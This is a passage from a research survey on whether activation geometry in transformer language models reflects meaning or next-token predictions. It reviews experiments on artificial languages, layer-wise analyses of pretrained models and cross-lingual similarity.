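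This is weak evidence for belief states. Several directions together can easily predict more than the best single one without being a set of probabilities, and Levinson raises this possibility for the cluster with the strongest result. The test also covers only the next token, so it can't show that the shapes carry information about later text. It isolates the contribution of a few directions, so we can learn little from it about distances between whole activations.

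Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known hidden variable to realistic text. While Gemma-2-2B generated 400,000 short documents, Jerpelea pushed its activations at each token along one of eight unrelated, nearly perpendicular sparse-autoencoder directions. The active direction followed a random walk around a ring, staying the same with probability 0.95 at each token and otherwise moving to one of its two neighbours. A new 110-million-parameter transformer then learned to predict the resulting text.

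A linear regression recovered the ideal observer's belief state from this model's activations with an R² of 0.49. A control model trained on text in which the active direction could jump to any of the other seven reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore came from detecting the traces each direction leaves in the text. Only the difference of 0.08 plausibly reflects learning the ring, and it disappeared on text before the first change of direction, where the ring is uninformative.

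Jerpelea also averaged the activations for each of the eight states. The averages initially formed a ring in the two leading principal components, but the ring disappeared from those components when Jerpelea used only text from before the first change of state. Soon after a change, the activations may still partly reflect the previous state, which is always a neighbour on the ring, and this alone could produce the ring of averages.

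A weaker ring remained in other directions. A circular pattern in the true order explained 38% of the variance among the averages, more than in any other of the 2,520 possible orders. The mean over all orders is always 2/7, or about 29%. Even without a fitted projection, neighbouring states tended to have the highest cosine similarity. In the control models, the true order did not stand out.

This is the best evidence so far that states without any special similarity in meaning can become closer in activation space because of the order in which they occur. The effect is modest, comes from one configuration, and concerns averages rather than the neighbours of individual contexts. The random walk is also the same forwards and backwards, so neighbouring states have similar pasts as well as similar futures, and either could explain the effect. Jerpelea proposes a sharper experiment that would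 use states with related meanings, such as colours, in an order unrelated to those meanings. The semantic and continuation accounts would then predict different neighbours.

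## Small transformers trained on artificial languages with known categories

In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis trained small transformers on artificial languages whose tokens fall into categories, such as shades of red. They report that the models first arrange contexts by shared category and only much later by next token alone. The first stage is consistent with the semantic account, but it may also reflect shared continuations, because the categories in these languages help to determine the next token.

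### One recorded next token per context

Most long contexts have only one recorded next token, and neural collapse would group their representations by that token alone. Yet language models evidently learn that "Mary broke the" should be followed by something rigid and inanimate. Zhao and colleagues asked how training on single next tokens could produce such categories.

Counts from real text confirm that long contexts rarely recur. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, indexed 360 billion tokens and looked up contexts from other documents. In the median case, only the last six tokens of a context appeared anywhere in the index. For more than half of positions, the longest matching stretch had only one recorded next token. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) found that nearly all contexts in batches of web documents were unique.

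Short contexts are an exception, because the opening words of a text often recur with different continuations. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such contexts could help a model learn categories, and they designed their languages to exclude them.

### Three languages

The first language has two colours and four shapes, which combine into eight labels such as RED_CIRCLE. Each input consists of an ID number, one of three shades of a colour and one of three variants of a shape, and the model has to predict the label. For example, the correct next token after "768 DARK_RED SMALL_CIRCLE" is RED_CIRCLE. The general terms "red" and "circle" never appear in an input. Each of the 800 inputs has a different ID, so no input occurs twice with different labels.

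The second language imitates a simple sentence. An input contains an ID, a determiner, up to three adjectives, a subject, a verb, another determiner and up to three more adjectives, and the model has to predict the object. Subjects and verbs each fall into ten categories, and each of the 100 combinations has its own class of object. Similarly, in English, "The girl ate the" suggests "cookie" and "The cat devoured the" suggests "tuna". Some verb categories are much more common than others, just as some words are in natural language.

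In the third language, brackets in the input mark a tree structure. Every token belongs to a category, and the last token must come from the same category as the closest earlier token that c-commands it, even if other tokens come between the two. One token c-commands another, in linguists' terms, if the node directly above the first also contains the second. In English, this relation helps to determine which noun "himself" can refer to.

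Zhao and colleagues trained transformers with one to eight layers and 4 to 256 dimensions for 10,000 epochs, or passes through the data. The models learned to predict only the final token of each example.

### Comparing activations with categories and labels

Zhao and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to track how contexts were arranged in the last layer during training. They correlated the inner products of the activations with two tables.

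The category table records how many categories two inputs share. In the first language, two red circles score 2, a red circle and a red square score 1, and a red circle and a blue square score 0. In the third language, only one category matters, so each pair scores 1 or 0. The label table gives 1 to pairs with the same label and 0 to all others, adjusted in the second language for unequal label frequencies.

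The two tables correlate at about 0.71 in the first language, because inputs with the same label also share every relevant category. About an eighth of pairs have the same label, half share one category and three-eighths share none. A model that represented only the labels would still have a correlation of about 0.71 with the category table, so even a modest fall from 1 can mean that the category structure has disappeared.

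Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without same-label pairs. They also checked whether inputs with different labels were more similar if they shared a category. Both measures rose early in training and fell later in all three languages, so the early category structure was not just a by-product of clustering by label.

### Categories first, labels later

| Language | Inputs | Labels | Category structure clear by | Weight updates by then | After 10,000 epochs |
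|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 800 | 8 | Epoch 30 | 30 | Large models close to pure label structure |
| Linear grammar | 10,000 | 100 | Epoch 30 | About 600 | Mostly label structure, with some other patterns |
| Tree grammar | 2,000 | 16 | Epoch 200 | About 800 | Categories still faintly visible |

In the first language, the correlation with the category table came close to 1 in some models. The last layer of those models must have represented DARK_RED and LIGHT_RED almost identically, because the difference between them has no effect on the label. At this stage, the layer kept mostly the distinctions that mattered for the next token.

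The largest models showed both stages most clearly. They had the highest early correlation with categories and the closest final match to labels. This rules out the explanation that models group contexts by category because they have too few dimensions to separate the labels. In the second and third languages, width mattered more than depth.

In the tree grammar, models with 8 or 16 dimensions retained much of their category structure to the end, while those with 64 or 128 lost more of it. This may be partly because 16 labels cannot all be equally far apart in 8 dimensions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the tree structure is also harder to learn and may favour a simpler arrangement when width is limited.

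These results are for the last layer. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues repeated the measurements at every layer and found that label structure was generally strongest near the output. In the first language, early and middle layers could still have category structure after the last layer had largely lost it. In the other two languages, upper layers often had both strong category structure and strong label structure.

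### Why categories come first

Zhao and colleagues reproduced both stages in a much simpler model, a spherical bag-of-words, which has no attention and only one layer of token vectors. The model adds up the vectors of the tokens in an input, so word order has no effect. It then scales the sum to length 1, which puts every input on the surface of a sphere, and multiplies the result by an output matrix.

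Two theorems describe the start and end of training. Both assume that the output matrix is fixed, with the label directions equally far apart, and that only the token vectors are trained. They also assume a simplified language in which all red inputs contain the same token for red.

The first theorem covers one training step from a starting point where the predictions are nearly uniform and the input vectors have roughly equal lengths and little alignment with their labels. Training on a red circle moves the vector for red towards RED_CIRCLE, which also moves every other red input in that direction. With m inputs per label, the combined effect is to move an input towards each label with a weight of

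(1 if it is the input's own label, otherwise 0) + m × (number of categories shared with that label).

With m = 5, a red circle moves towards RED_CIRCLE with weight 11, towards each of the four labels that share its colour or shape with weight 5, and towards the other three with weight 0. The table gives the cosines between the resulting movements, along with the cosines at the end of training.

| Pair of inputs | First step | End of training |
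|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 0.40 | −0.14 |
| Red circle, blue circle | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| Red circle, blue square | −0.70 | −0.14 |

Sharing a colour has a larger effect than sharing a shape because four labels have each colour and only two have each shape.

The second theorem assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss. Each input's vector then points exactly in the direction of its label, so the vectors of any two inputs with different labels have the same cosine as in neural collapse, which is −1/7 for eight labels. This is possible because each input has a unique ID, which lets training adjust its vector independently. The vectors must also be scaled to length 1, because otherwise the category structure would remain even at the end of training.

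Zhao and colleagues observed the transition between the two stages in simulations, but the theorems do not cover it. The theorems also don't explain how a model learns that dark red and light red belong together. In a simulation on the full language, which has separate tokens for the shades, the model still went through both stages. This is probably because both shades precede the same four labels, so training moves their vectors in similar directions. Each whole context has only one next token, but an individual token can appear in several contexts with different next tokens. Shared next tokens may therefore still produce the categories at the level of individual tokens.

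### Are the categories semantic?

Zhao and colleagues use "semantic" as shorthand for structured similarity between contexts, and don't claim that their categories capture meaning in the ordinary sense. Every category in their tables affects the next token, which makes it hard to tell whether neighbourhoods track semantic similarity or shared continuations.

In the tree grammar, contexts in the same category have the same set of possible next tokens. An ideal observer who knew the grammar but had not memorised the training examples would make the same prediction after every context in a category. The continuation account therefore predicts the early clusters for a model that has learned the grammar. It also fits the later clusters, which follow the particular token that the model predicts after each context once it has memorised the examples.

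The colour language appears to offer better evidence for the semantic account. A red circle and a red square never have the same next token, so their correct predictions differ as much as those for a red circle and a blue square. Yet early in training, the two red inputs lie closer together in activation space than the red circle and the blue square do.

But the continuation account is about the model's own predictions, which are often wrong when the model is only partly trained. A model that has learned something about colour but has not yet combined it with shape will give RED_SQUARE some probability after a red circle. The bag-of-words model does this after its first training step. Its output matrix is fixed, which also makes the distance between two inputs almost the same as the distance between their logits, so inputs that lie close together necessarily have similar predictions.

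Zhao and colleagues derived both of their tables from the rules of the language, not from the model's predictions at each stage. A third table, of similarities between those predictions, would show whether the category structure goes beyond what the predictions share. A more decisive test would use a language with a category that has no effect on the token after the context but that the model could learn from predictions elsewhere in the data. If contexts still clustered by that category, similarity between their next tokens could not explain the clustering.

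### From 10,000 passes to pretraining

Developers train language models on the same data far fewer times. According to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), most early large models were trained for a single epoch, and about four epochs is now a widely cited practical limit. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that with a fixed amount of text, the loss on unseen text was lowest after about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters and after about 4 for one with 2 billion. Wu and Papyan trained their models for at most 10 epochs, and the models moved towards label structure without reaching it.

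Training the bag-of-words model for only a single pass would remove the mechanism behind the second stage. An input's ID can move it away from its category only if the model sees that input again, because no other input contains that ID. The vectors for colours and shapes would still improve with every new example. Real text has no such IDs, although a model can learn to recognise a passage from an unusual combination of words. Zhao and colleagues leave training on fresh data to future work.

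Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, give a rough idea of how many passes each stage needs. They trained small transformers to predict the next token at every position. In their first language, any of the 50 tokens in category M could precede any of the 50 in category N, and categories P and Q were paired in the same way. They gave the trained models artificial input embeddings on the line between the average M embedding and the average P embedding. If a model has learned M as a region of the space, vectors near the M average should lead it to predict N tokens.

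In the largest model, this pattern appeared by iteration 300, after two to three passes through the data, which is within the length of ordinary pretraining. By iteration 76,000, after about 600 passes, it had weakened, and later even the M average no longer led to N tokens. The result concerns input embeddings rather than activations, and all the tokens in each category have the same possible successors.

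Models of different sizes were compared on a second language over about 128 passes. The smallest model continued to predict familiar and new combinations almost equally well, while the largest increasingly favoured combinations from its training data. As in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, larger models moved further from the shared categories.

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, found evidence that broad categories also emerge early in ordinary pretraining. They tracked GPT-2 small's predictions after phrases such as "gave … to the" and "goes to the". Predictions for verbs of giving diverged from those for verbs of motion about 50 training steps before predictions for verbs within either class diverged from one another. For two other verb classes, the two divergences began at the same time. The study measured predictions, not distances between activations.

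The later stage looks different in real language models. In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) examined pretraining checkpoints from two open model families, Pythia and OLMo-2. He grouped activations in the next-to-last layer by the token that came next, averaged each group and sorted the averages into ten categories. He then divided the variance of the activations into differences between categories, between tokens within a category, and between contexts with the same next token.

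In Pythia, the share of variance between categories rose from about 0.03 to a peak of 0.15–0.21 within the first thousand steps, then fell to about 0.06. In four of the six model sizes, it later rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. In OLMo-2, the share was 0.20 at an early checkpoint, fell to 0.08, recovered to 0.12 and ended at 0.11. Grouping tokens by part of speech instead gave a similar curve for OLMo-2. Abrahao concludes that category structure does not simply dissolve in real models, although extrapolating from the artificial languages would suggest that it does. He does not know why the share did not recover in one Pythia model.

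Contexts with the same next token converged on one point in the artificial languages, but not in Pythia. There, the share of variance within these groups of contexts fell to about two-thirds early in training and then rose above 83%. It was between 79% and 91% in 13 of the 14 finished models that Abrahao examined. So even near the output, contexts that precede the same token can lie far apart. Some of this spread must reflect differences in the probabilities of other tokens, and some may reflect topic or later continuations. Abrahao's categories are groups of next tokens, so his measurements cannot separate these possibilities.

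## Pretrained models: distance compared with next-token predictions, layer by layer

Ordinary text isn't labelled with hidden states or categories, but a pretrained model gives a next-token distribution after every context. Researchers can therefore compare the distance between two contexts' activations at each layer with the difference between the model's predictions for those contexts. Several studies find that activations reflect predictions more closely in later layers, but they differ on the depth at which this change occurs. Few measure both predictions and semantic similarity.

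### Full stops and other tokens

Haim and McNamee (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, which also circulated as *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*. They tested three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. One set contained 1,000 passages of 15 tokens, and another contained 1,000 passages of 500 to 600 tokens. They ran the models on each set twice, once with the words in their original order and once with the words shuffled.

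They compared activations at the final full stop, which is the same token in every passage, and separately at the fourth token from the end, which varies. A set of 1,000 passages gives 499,500 pairs. For each layer, they computed the rank correlation across pairs between the distance separating the two activations and the symmetric KL divergence between the model's final predictions. They plot the correlations but give no values in the text, so the results below describe the shape of the curves, not their height.

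For the full stops, both Euclidean and angular distance correlated positively with the difference in prediction, and the correlation rose gradually with depth. For the differing tokens, angular distance had no correlation with the difference in prediction in the early layers but a clear positive one in roughly the last third of layers, while Euclidean distance had no stable relationship with it at any depth.

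Angles and Euclidean distance can give different results only because vectors differ in length, so Haim and McNamee infer that length varies a great deal among different tokens for reasons unrelated to the prediction. In the same late layers, a researcher would therefore find support for the continuation account using angles but little using Euclidean distance.

Haim and McNamee describe a sharp transition between two phases of computation, but in these correlations it appears only for the differing tokens. The current token is a confound there, since two contexts that end in "of" lead to similar predictions partly because they share that token. The full stops don't have this confound, and for them the change is gradual.

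For shuffled text, angles and predictions showed no consistent alignment. The paper treats this as a negative control, which is only partly convincing. A model still predicts a next token after shuffled words, and its last activation still determines that prediction, so if late angles tracked predictions in general, they should do so here too. Perhaps predictions after shuffled text are too similar to one another for an alignment to be detectable. If not, the relationship holds only for coherent text.

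Like any correlation over all pairs, these don't establish that a context's ten nearest neighbours have similar predictions.

A separate measurement concerned how many dimensions the activations occupy. With λᵢ for the spread along the ith of d perpendicular directions, the participation ratio is

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

If the spread is equal in ten directions and zero elsewhere, the ratio is 10, and if all of it is in one direction, the ratio is 1. For the full stops, the ratio rose and fell in the early layers, then stayed fairly stable. For the differing tokens, the curve was broader, often with several peaks. Ordered text tended to occupy more dimensions than shuffled text, and untrained models had quite different curves. So the models learn to spread out coherent contexts in the early layers, but the ratio doesn't measure which contexts end up near each other.

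### Calendar arithmetic

To find out which activations affect the answer, Haim and McNamee gave the models 144 prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from May is", one for each combination of twelve intervals and twelve starting months. When only the logits of the twelve months were compared, Llama answered 95% of the prompts correctly, Mistral 85% and Qwen 70%.

The first kind of intervention changed how the model represented the input. For each layer, they averaged the activations at the month token over all prompts containing "May" and did the same for "June". They then subtracted the May average from the June average and added the result to the activation at "May". If the model then treats the month as June, its answer should move from September to October. They altered the interval in the same way.

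The second kind changed the output. They grouped the prompts by the month the model predicted and averaged the activations at the final token within each group. The September group includes "Four months from May" and "One month from August". They added the difference between the October and September averages to the final token's activation. For both kinds, they measured how much the logit of the new answer rose relative to that of the old one.

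Changes to the input had a larger effect than changes to the output in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and a smaller effect in the last third. The same pattern appeared for days of the week (49 prompts) and hours on a clock (144 prompts). The crossover came at a similar depth in all three tasks, to within 2.5% of the model's depth by one criterion.

This is good evidence that information about the answer reaches the final token before the last third of the layers, but weaker evidence about neighbourhoods, because the two interventions act on different positions. A change at "May" can affect the answer only if attention carries it to the final token, so a change made after the last attention step has no effect, however the activations are arranged. The crossover therefore partly reflects when information moves between positions, and doesn't by itself show that the neighbours at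 any one position changed.

The task can't separate the two accounts either, because prompts in the September group share both a next token and the meaning of the answer.

### Direction and length

Haim and McNamee then tested direction and length separately. They replaced an activation's direction with the average direction of the target group but kept its original length. At the final token, this changed the answer in the last third of the layers. Changing only the length had little or no effect at any layer.

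The form of the softmax helps to explain this. Write the vector that enters the unembedding as its length ‖h‖ times its direction ĥ. The prediction is then

p = softmax(‖h‖ Wĥ).

The vector's direction determines the order of the tokens, and its length multiplies all the logits by the same factor. The length acts like the inverse of temperature, a number that divides the logits to make a prediction more or less confident. Suppose three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the length changes the probabilities to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the prediction becomes more confident but the top token stays the same.

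This argument applies to the vector after the final normalisation. That step removes the activation's own length, so rescaling the last layer's output before it doesn't even change the model's confidence.

Replacing the direction at the month or interval token had almost no effect at any layer, although adding a difference vector to the same tokens had worked well in the early layers. The paper concludes that angles become causally important only late in the model. But the two interventions differ in more than their effect on the activation's length, because replacing the direction also removes everything specific to that prompt, while adding a vector preserves the rest of the activation. A fairer test would add the same difference vector and then restore the original length.

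### No measure of meaning

Haim and McNamee write that angular proximity in late layers "does not merely reflect semantic similarity" but captures the similarity of predictions. Their study supports the claim that late-layer angles track predictions. But they didn't measure semantic similarity, and contexts with similar topics often lead to similar predictions, so the study can't show that the angles track predictions better than they track topic. They also didn't test continuations beyond the next token.

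### Subject and answer letter

Multiple-choice questions come closer to a fair test, because topic and next token vary almost independently. Two anatomy questions can have different answers, and a question about anatomy can have the same answer, "B", as one about contract law. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) used 9,181 questions from MMLU, a test with 57 subjects and four options per question. They recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt in six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families.

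Their clustering method identifies regions where activations are unusually dense, so they didn't have to choose the number of clusters in advance. They used the adjusted Rand index to compare the clusters with subjects and with correct answers. This index is 0 when the clusters match the labels no better than chance and 1 when they match perfectly.

They tested each model with the question alone, with up to five worked examples before it ("few-shot" prompting), and after fine-tuning on similar questions. They chose the amount of fine-tuning so that accuracy roughly matched that of five-example prompting.

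| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with subject, early layers, five examples | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Match with answer, late layers, five examples | below 0.05 | 0.35–0.40 | below 0.05 |
| Match with answer, late layers, fine-tuned | about 0.25 | about 0.45 | about 0.2 |

With five examples in the prompt, 75 of the 77 clusters at layer 4 of Llama 3 8B had more than 80% of their members from a single subject. Without examples, the match with subject did not exceed 0.27 in any model. Part of this difference may arise because activations clustered when prompts shared a long stretch of text. The examples came from a set with only five per subject, so prompts on the same subject apparently contained the same five examples in different orders.

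Prompts from different subjects had different examples, so shared examples can't explain why the medicine cluster was close to biology, or mathematics to physics and chemistry. Shared vocabulary could have contributed, but this is still fairly good evidence that neighbourhoods in early layers follow topic even when the next token varies.

The highest possible figures for answers are low because the index compares clusters with the correct answers, and the models' own predictions were often wrong. The fine-tuned models had accuracies of 65%, 78.5% and 62%. If the four letters are equally common and mistakes are spread evenly, clusters that perfectly matched the models' own choices would have an index of about 0.28, 0.51 and 0.24, respectively. The fine-tuned models came close to these values, so their late activations must have grouped mainly by predicted letter.

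With five examples, the two smaller models were about as accurate as their fine-tuned versions, but their late activations hardly clustered by answer letter. In Llama 3 8B, a single cluster held 70% of the questions. Doimo and colleagues suggest that uncertain predictions lie close to the boundaries between answers and so don't form separate groups. This is compatible with the continuation account. If a model gives A 40% and B 35% in one context, and the reverse in another, the two next-token distributions are nearly the same although the top letter differs. Comparing activations with the full distributions would be a better test than comparing them with a single letter.

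Fine-tuning models to answer questions with the right letter changed neighbourhoods mostly in the second half of the network. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral, the share of a question's nearest neighbours that stayed the same after fine-tuning fell from about 0.5 at layer 13 to 0.3 at layer 17.

### The effect of the training objective

An older experiment helps establish that next-token training causes the late change. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained six-layer transformers to predict the next token, fill in masked tokens, or translate into another language. The models had the same architecture, starting weights and training text.

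They picked 100 common words, collected 1,000 occurrences of each, and found the nearest neighbours of each occurrence at every layer. They then counted how often neighbours shared a property such as the preceding or following token. Comparing occurrences of the same word keeps the current token constant, and the method measures neighbourhoods directly instead of correlating all pairs.

In the next-token model, neighbours in higher layers shared the previous token less often and the following token more often. Voita and colleagues found a similar pattern in grammar, using tags that record what a word combines with on its left and right. Through the lower layers, neighbours became more alike in the left-hand part of the tag, which describes words already in the input. In higher layers, they became less alike in that part and more alike in the right-hand part, which describes words still to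 come.

The other tasks produced different neighbourhoods. In the masked-token model, neighbours' preceding and following tokens became more alike up to the second layer and less alike after that, while information about the current token's identity faded and then returned near the top. The translation model kept most of the information about the current token throughout. Since only the task differed, the next-token model's shift from past to future must come from its objective. The models were small. The study also didn't measure topic, so it can't show whether neighbours that shared a following token had similar meanings.

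### Where the change happens

In larger models, activations have a higher intrinsic dimension in the middle layers than in earlier or later ones. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which activations vary within a small neighbourhood. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, estimated it for five 32-layer models, using 20-token passages from three collections of text. The estimates were in the tens, out of 4,096 available dimensions. They were high from about layer 6 or 7 to layer 20 in four models, and from about layer 17 to 23 in the fifth, OPT. On shuffled text, they stayed low in every layer.

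To compare neighbourhoods between layers, Cheng and colleagues took each passage's nearest neighbour in layer A and looked up its rank among the passage's neighbours in layer B. For N passages, with r_B(i, j) for that rank, the measure is

Δ(A → B) = (2/N²) Σ r_B(i, j), summed over passages i with nearest neighbour j in A.

A value near 0 means that nearest neighbours in A are also close in B, and a value near 1 means that A is uninformative about B. Nearest neighbours in the high-dimensional layers were often far apart in the first layer, so neighbourhoods no longer depended mainly on the current token. Different models also had similar neighbourhoods in these layers.

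In these layers, small classifiers trained on the activations were worse at recovering a sentence's length and which words it contained, but they were at or near their best accuracy in judging whether it was grammatical and whether it made sense. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models first complete an abstract analysis of the text in these layers. But information that a classifier can recover may have little influence on which contexts are neighbours. The study also didn't compare distances with predictions, although models in which the phase started earlier predicted text better (a rank correlation of 0.65 between onset and average surprisal).

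Predictions take shape later. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) applied the logit lens to GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models. The KL divergence between each layer's prediction and the final one barely fell until about halfway through the network, then dropped quickly. Over the layers where it dropped, "prediction neurons", which strongly raise the logits of particular tokens, became more common, peaking at about 85% of the depth. In the final layers, neurons that lower the logits of particular tokens outnumbered them.

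Lad and colleagues propose that a model first combines tokens into words and names, then builds features of the text, then converts these into predictions, and finally sharpens them. They add that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and several stages can overlap. The logit lens detects only information that already lies in the directions the unembedding uses, so if a middle layer arranged contexts by their likely continuations in other directions, the lens would not detect it.

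Information about the past can also persist almost to the end. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) trained a linear classifier to recover the previous token from the activations of a standard 12-layer transformer, and the classifier's loss rose from 2.16 at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12. The paper also tested models with two vectors per position, a "state" vector that stores the text so far and a separate vector for the prediction. The state vector retained the previous token up to its top layer, and it predicted the next token about as poorly as a simple table of word pairs. This suggests that ordinary transformers discard the past so abruptly because a single vector has to both store the text and predict the next token.

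| Study | Change | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues | Neighbours share the previous token less and the next token more | Across six layers |
| Cheng and colleagues | Neighbours differ most from those in the first layer | Mostly layers 6–20 of 32 |
| Doimo and colleagues | Clusters by subject give way to fewer clusters, sometimes by answer | About halfway |
| Lad and colleagues | Provisional predictions approach the final one | From about halfway |
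| Haim and McNamee | Angles between differing tokens start to track predictions | About two thirds |
| *Which State Should Prediction Read?* | Information about the previous token drops sharply | Last two of 12 layers |

The depths need not agree, since activations can contain the information needed for a prediction well before it dominates the angles between them. The depths are consistent with a sequence in which the current token loses influence first, topic and grammar are prominent in the middle layers, and predictions shape the arrangement near the end. No study has traced the whole sequence in one model. Doimo and colleagues also found subject clusters as early as layer 3 or 4 when the prompt included examples.

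### Size and the last layer

Model size may affect whether distances in late layers reflect predictions. Xu, in *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, tested whether distances at each layer aligned more with the directions the unembedding uses than with random directions. In ten models, they did at intermediate layers, with a peak difference of 9 to 24 standard deviations. During training, Pythia models with at least 2,048 dimensions kept this alignment in their late layers, but those with at most 1,024 gradually lost it, even as their predictions improved.

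A few dominant directions caused this by moving away from the directions the unembedding uses. Removing the dominant directions restored the alignment, so the small models still contained the structure, but ordinary distances no longer showed it. The three models Haim and McNamee tested all belong to the larger group, so their results may not hold for small ones.

Xu later rewrote the paper around a different finding about the final activation, as *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026). He altered final activations along the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least, and compared the effects with those of random changes of the same length. In ten models, the changes along the weak directions moved the logits less than the random ones did, but changed the prediction several times as much on average. A small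 change in logits can matter when several tokens are likely. After "She poured the milk into the", for example, both "cup" and "glass" are likely, and a small change in the difference between their logits can reverse the model's choice.

The results vary widely around the average. Depending on the model, the weak directions had the larger effect on the prediction in only 47% to 68% of the texts, and a tenth of the texts accounted for most of the extra loss. In those texts, two final activations can be close together even though the model gives different words the highest probability. In theory, distant activations can also give nearly the same prediction. So even at the last layer, an activation's nearest neighbours by distance may not be its nearest neighbours by prediction, and vice versa.

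### The missing regression

No published study appears to relate activation distance to both similarity of meaning and similarity of next-token predictions in one regression. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* measures activation distance and KL divergence at every layer, but only for words with several senses. Zhao and colleagues use artificial languages in which categories and labels are competing explanations, but the categories help determine the next token.

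The regression by Schiekiera and colleagues comes closest to this comparison. It predicts the similarity of two nouns' activations from older word vectors, the average similarity in other language models, and the model's own word associations. On held-out words, the full regression explained about 59% of the variance on average. Adding the forced-choice associations raised the variance explained by about 2 percentage points, and adding free associations raised it by 0.2. Most of the explanatory power came from the other models, whose activations could reflect meaning, continuation or both. The associations are answers to a separate prompt, so they don't measure the model's next-token predictions after the noun in its original context.

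Most of the data for a better test already exist. A researcher could take the passages and predictions from Haim and McNamee, add similarity scores from human raters or a sentence encoder, and compute both partial correlations at every layer. The MMLU questions would help separate semantic similarity from shared continuations, because a question's subject barely predicts its answer letter.

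## Pretrained models: distance compared with similarity of meaning

In pretrained models, words, translations and sentences with similar meanings lie closer together than unrelated ones, most clearly in the middle layers. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the prompt, and sometimes it appears only after researchers remove a few directions with very large variance. Most of these studies did not measure continuations, so some of the closeness may come from similar predictions about the following text rather than similar meaning.

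### Words

Schiekiera and colleagues gave their two word-association tasks to eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and collected over 17.5 million responses. They also recorded the activations at each of 5,000 nouns in four kinds of text: 50 sentences from the web (averaging the results), the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", and the instructions for each task. The table shows the correlation between the similarity of two nouns' activations and the similarity of the model's associations for them, averaged over layers and models.

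| Text around the noun | Forced choice | Free association |
|---|---|---|
| 50 web sentences, averaged | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Question about the word's meaning | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Forced-choice instructions | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Free-association instructions | 0.46 | 0.20 |

The match with forced choice was best at about 30% of the network's depth for the three fixed prompts and at about 72% for the web sentences. Individual models also varied widely around the averages, from 0.08 for Qwen2.5-7B with web sentences to 0.55 for Gemma-2-9B with the forced-choice instructions.

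The fixed prompts distinguish between the two accounts better than the web sentences do. After "What is the meaning of the word dog", the next token is very likely a question mark, and the same is true for "scalpel" or almost any other noun. Because the next-token distributions barely differ, next-token similarity can hardly explain why the activations of related nouns were still closer together.

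The current token could explain much of this, because it is the noun itself, and its input embedding already reflects its meaning. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) compared the input embeddings of 301 words with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people. For each of 28 scales, such as kind to cruel, the researchers measured how far a word's embedding pointed towards one end. These positions correlated with the human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, before any layer had processed the words. Schiekiera and colleagues left the input embeddings out of their comparison, so their results don't show how much the layers added.

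The association scores come from the model's own answers, so the correlation also relates the activation at a noun to what the model would write about it many tokens later. The continuation account also predicts such a correlation, if continuations are taken to extend beyond the next token. The scores also vary with the model that produced them. A simple classifier given a noun's forced-choice similarities to 1,000 other nouns could identify which of the eight models had produced them 99.96% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. It could not do this if the scores measured only what the nouns mean in English.

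Comparisons that did not use the model's own answers gave mixed results. Activation similarity correlated at 0.20 with FastText word vectors, at 0.11 with BERT, and at 0.74 with the average similarity in the other seven models, which fits both accounts. The study used no human ratings.

The match was weaker for individual neighbourhoods. Of the 200 nouns nearest to a given one by activation, 29% were also among the 200 nearest by forced choice, compared with 4% expected by chance. The overlap with other models' neighbourhoods was 56%.

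### Translations

If the activations of a sentence and its translation are close, shared next tokens are unlikely to be the reason.

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that a model's middle layers form a common space in which inputs with similar meanings lie close together, whatever their language or format. They tested this on 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences, using four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama-2 and Llama-3 were trained mainly on English text, Baichuan-2 mainly on Chinese, and BLOOM on a more balanced mixture of languages. In the middle layers, the cosine similarity between translations rose above 0.8 in some models. Random pairs can also have high cosine similarity, so Wu and colleagues subtracted the average for pairs that were not translations. Translations were still clearly more similar than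 this baseline, but only in the middle layers.

This fits the semantic account in the middle layers and the continuation account near the output, where the model has to produce a token in one language. However, Wu and colleagues added "This represents" after each English sentence and the equivalent words after each Chinese one, because models often switch to their main language after a complete sentence. The added words prompt the model to explain what the sentence is about, so the continuations of two translations differ in their tokens but agree in meaning. Other templates gave similar results, but the closeness of the translations may still partly reflect what the model is about to write.

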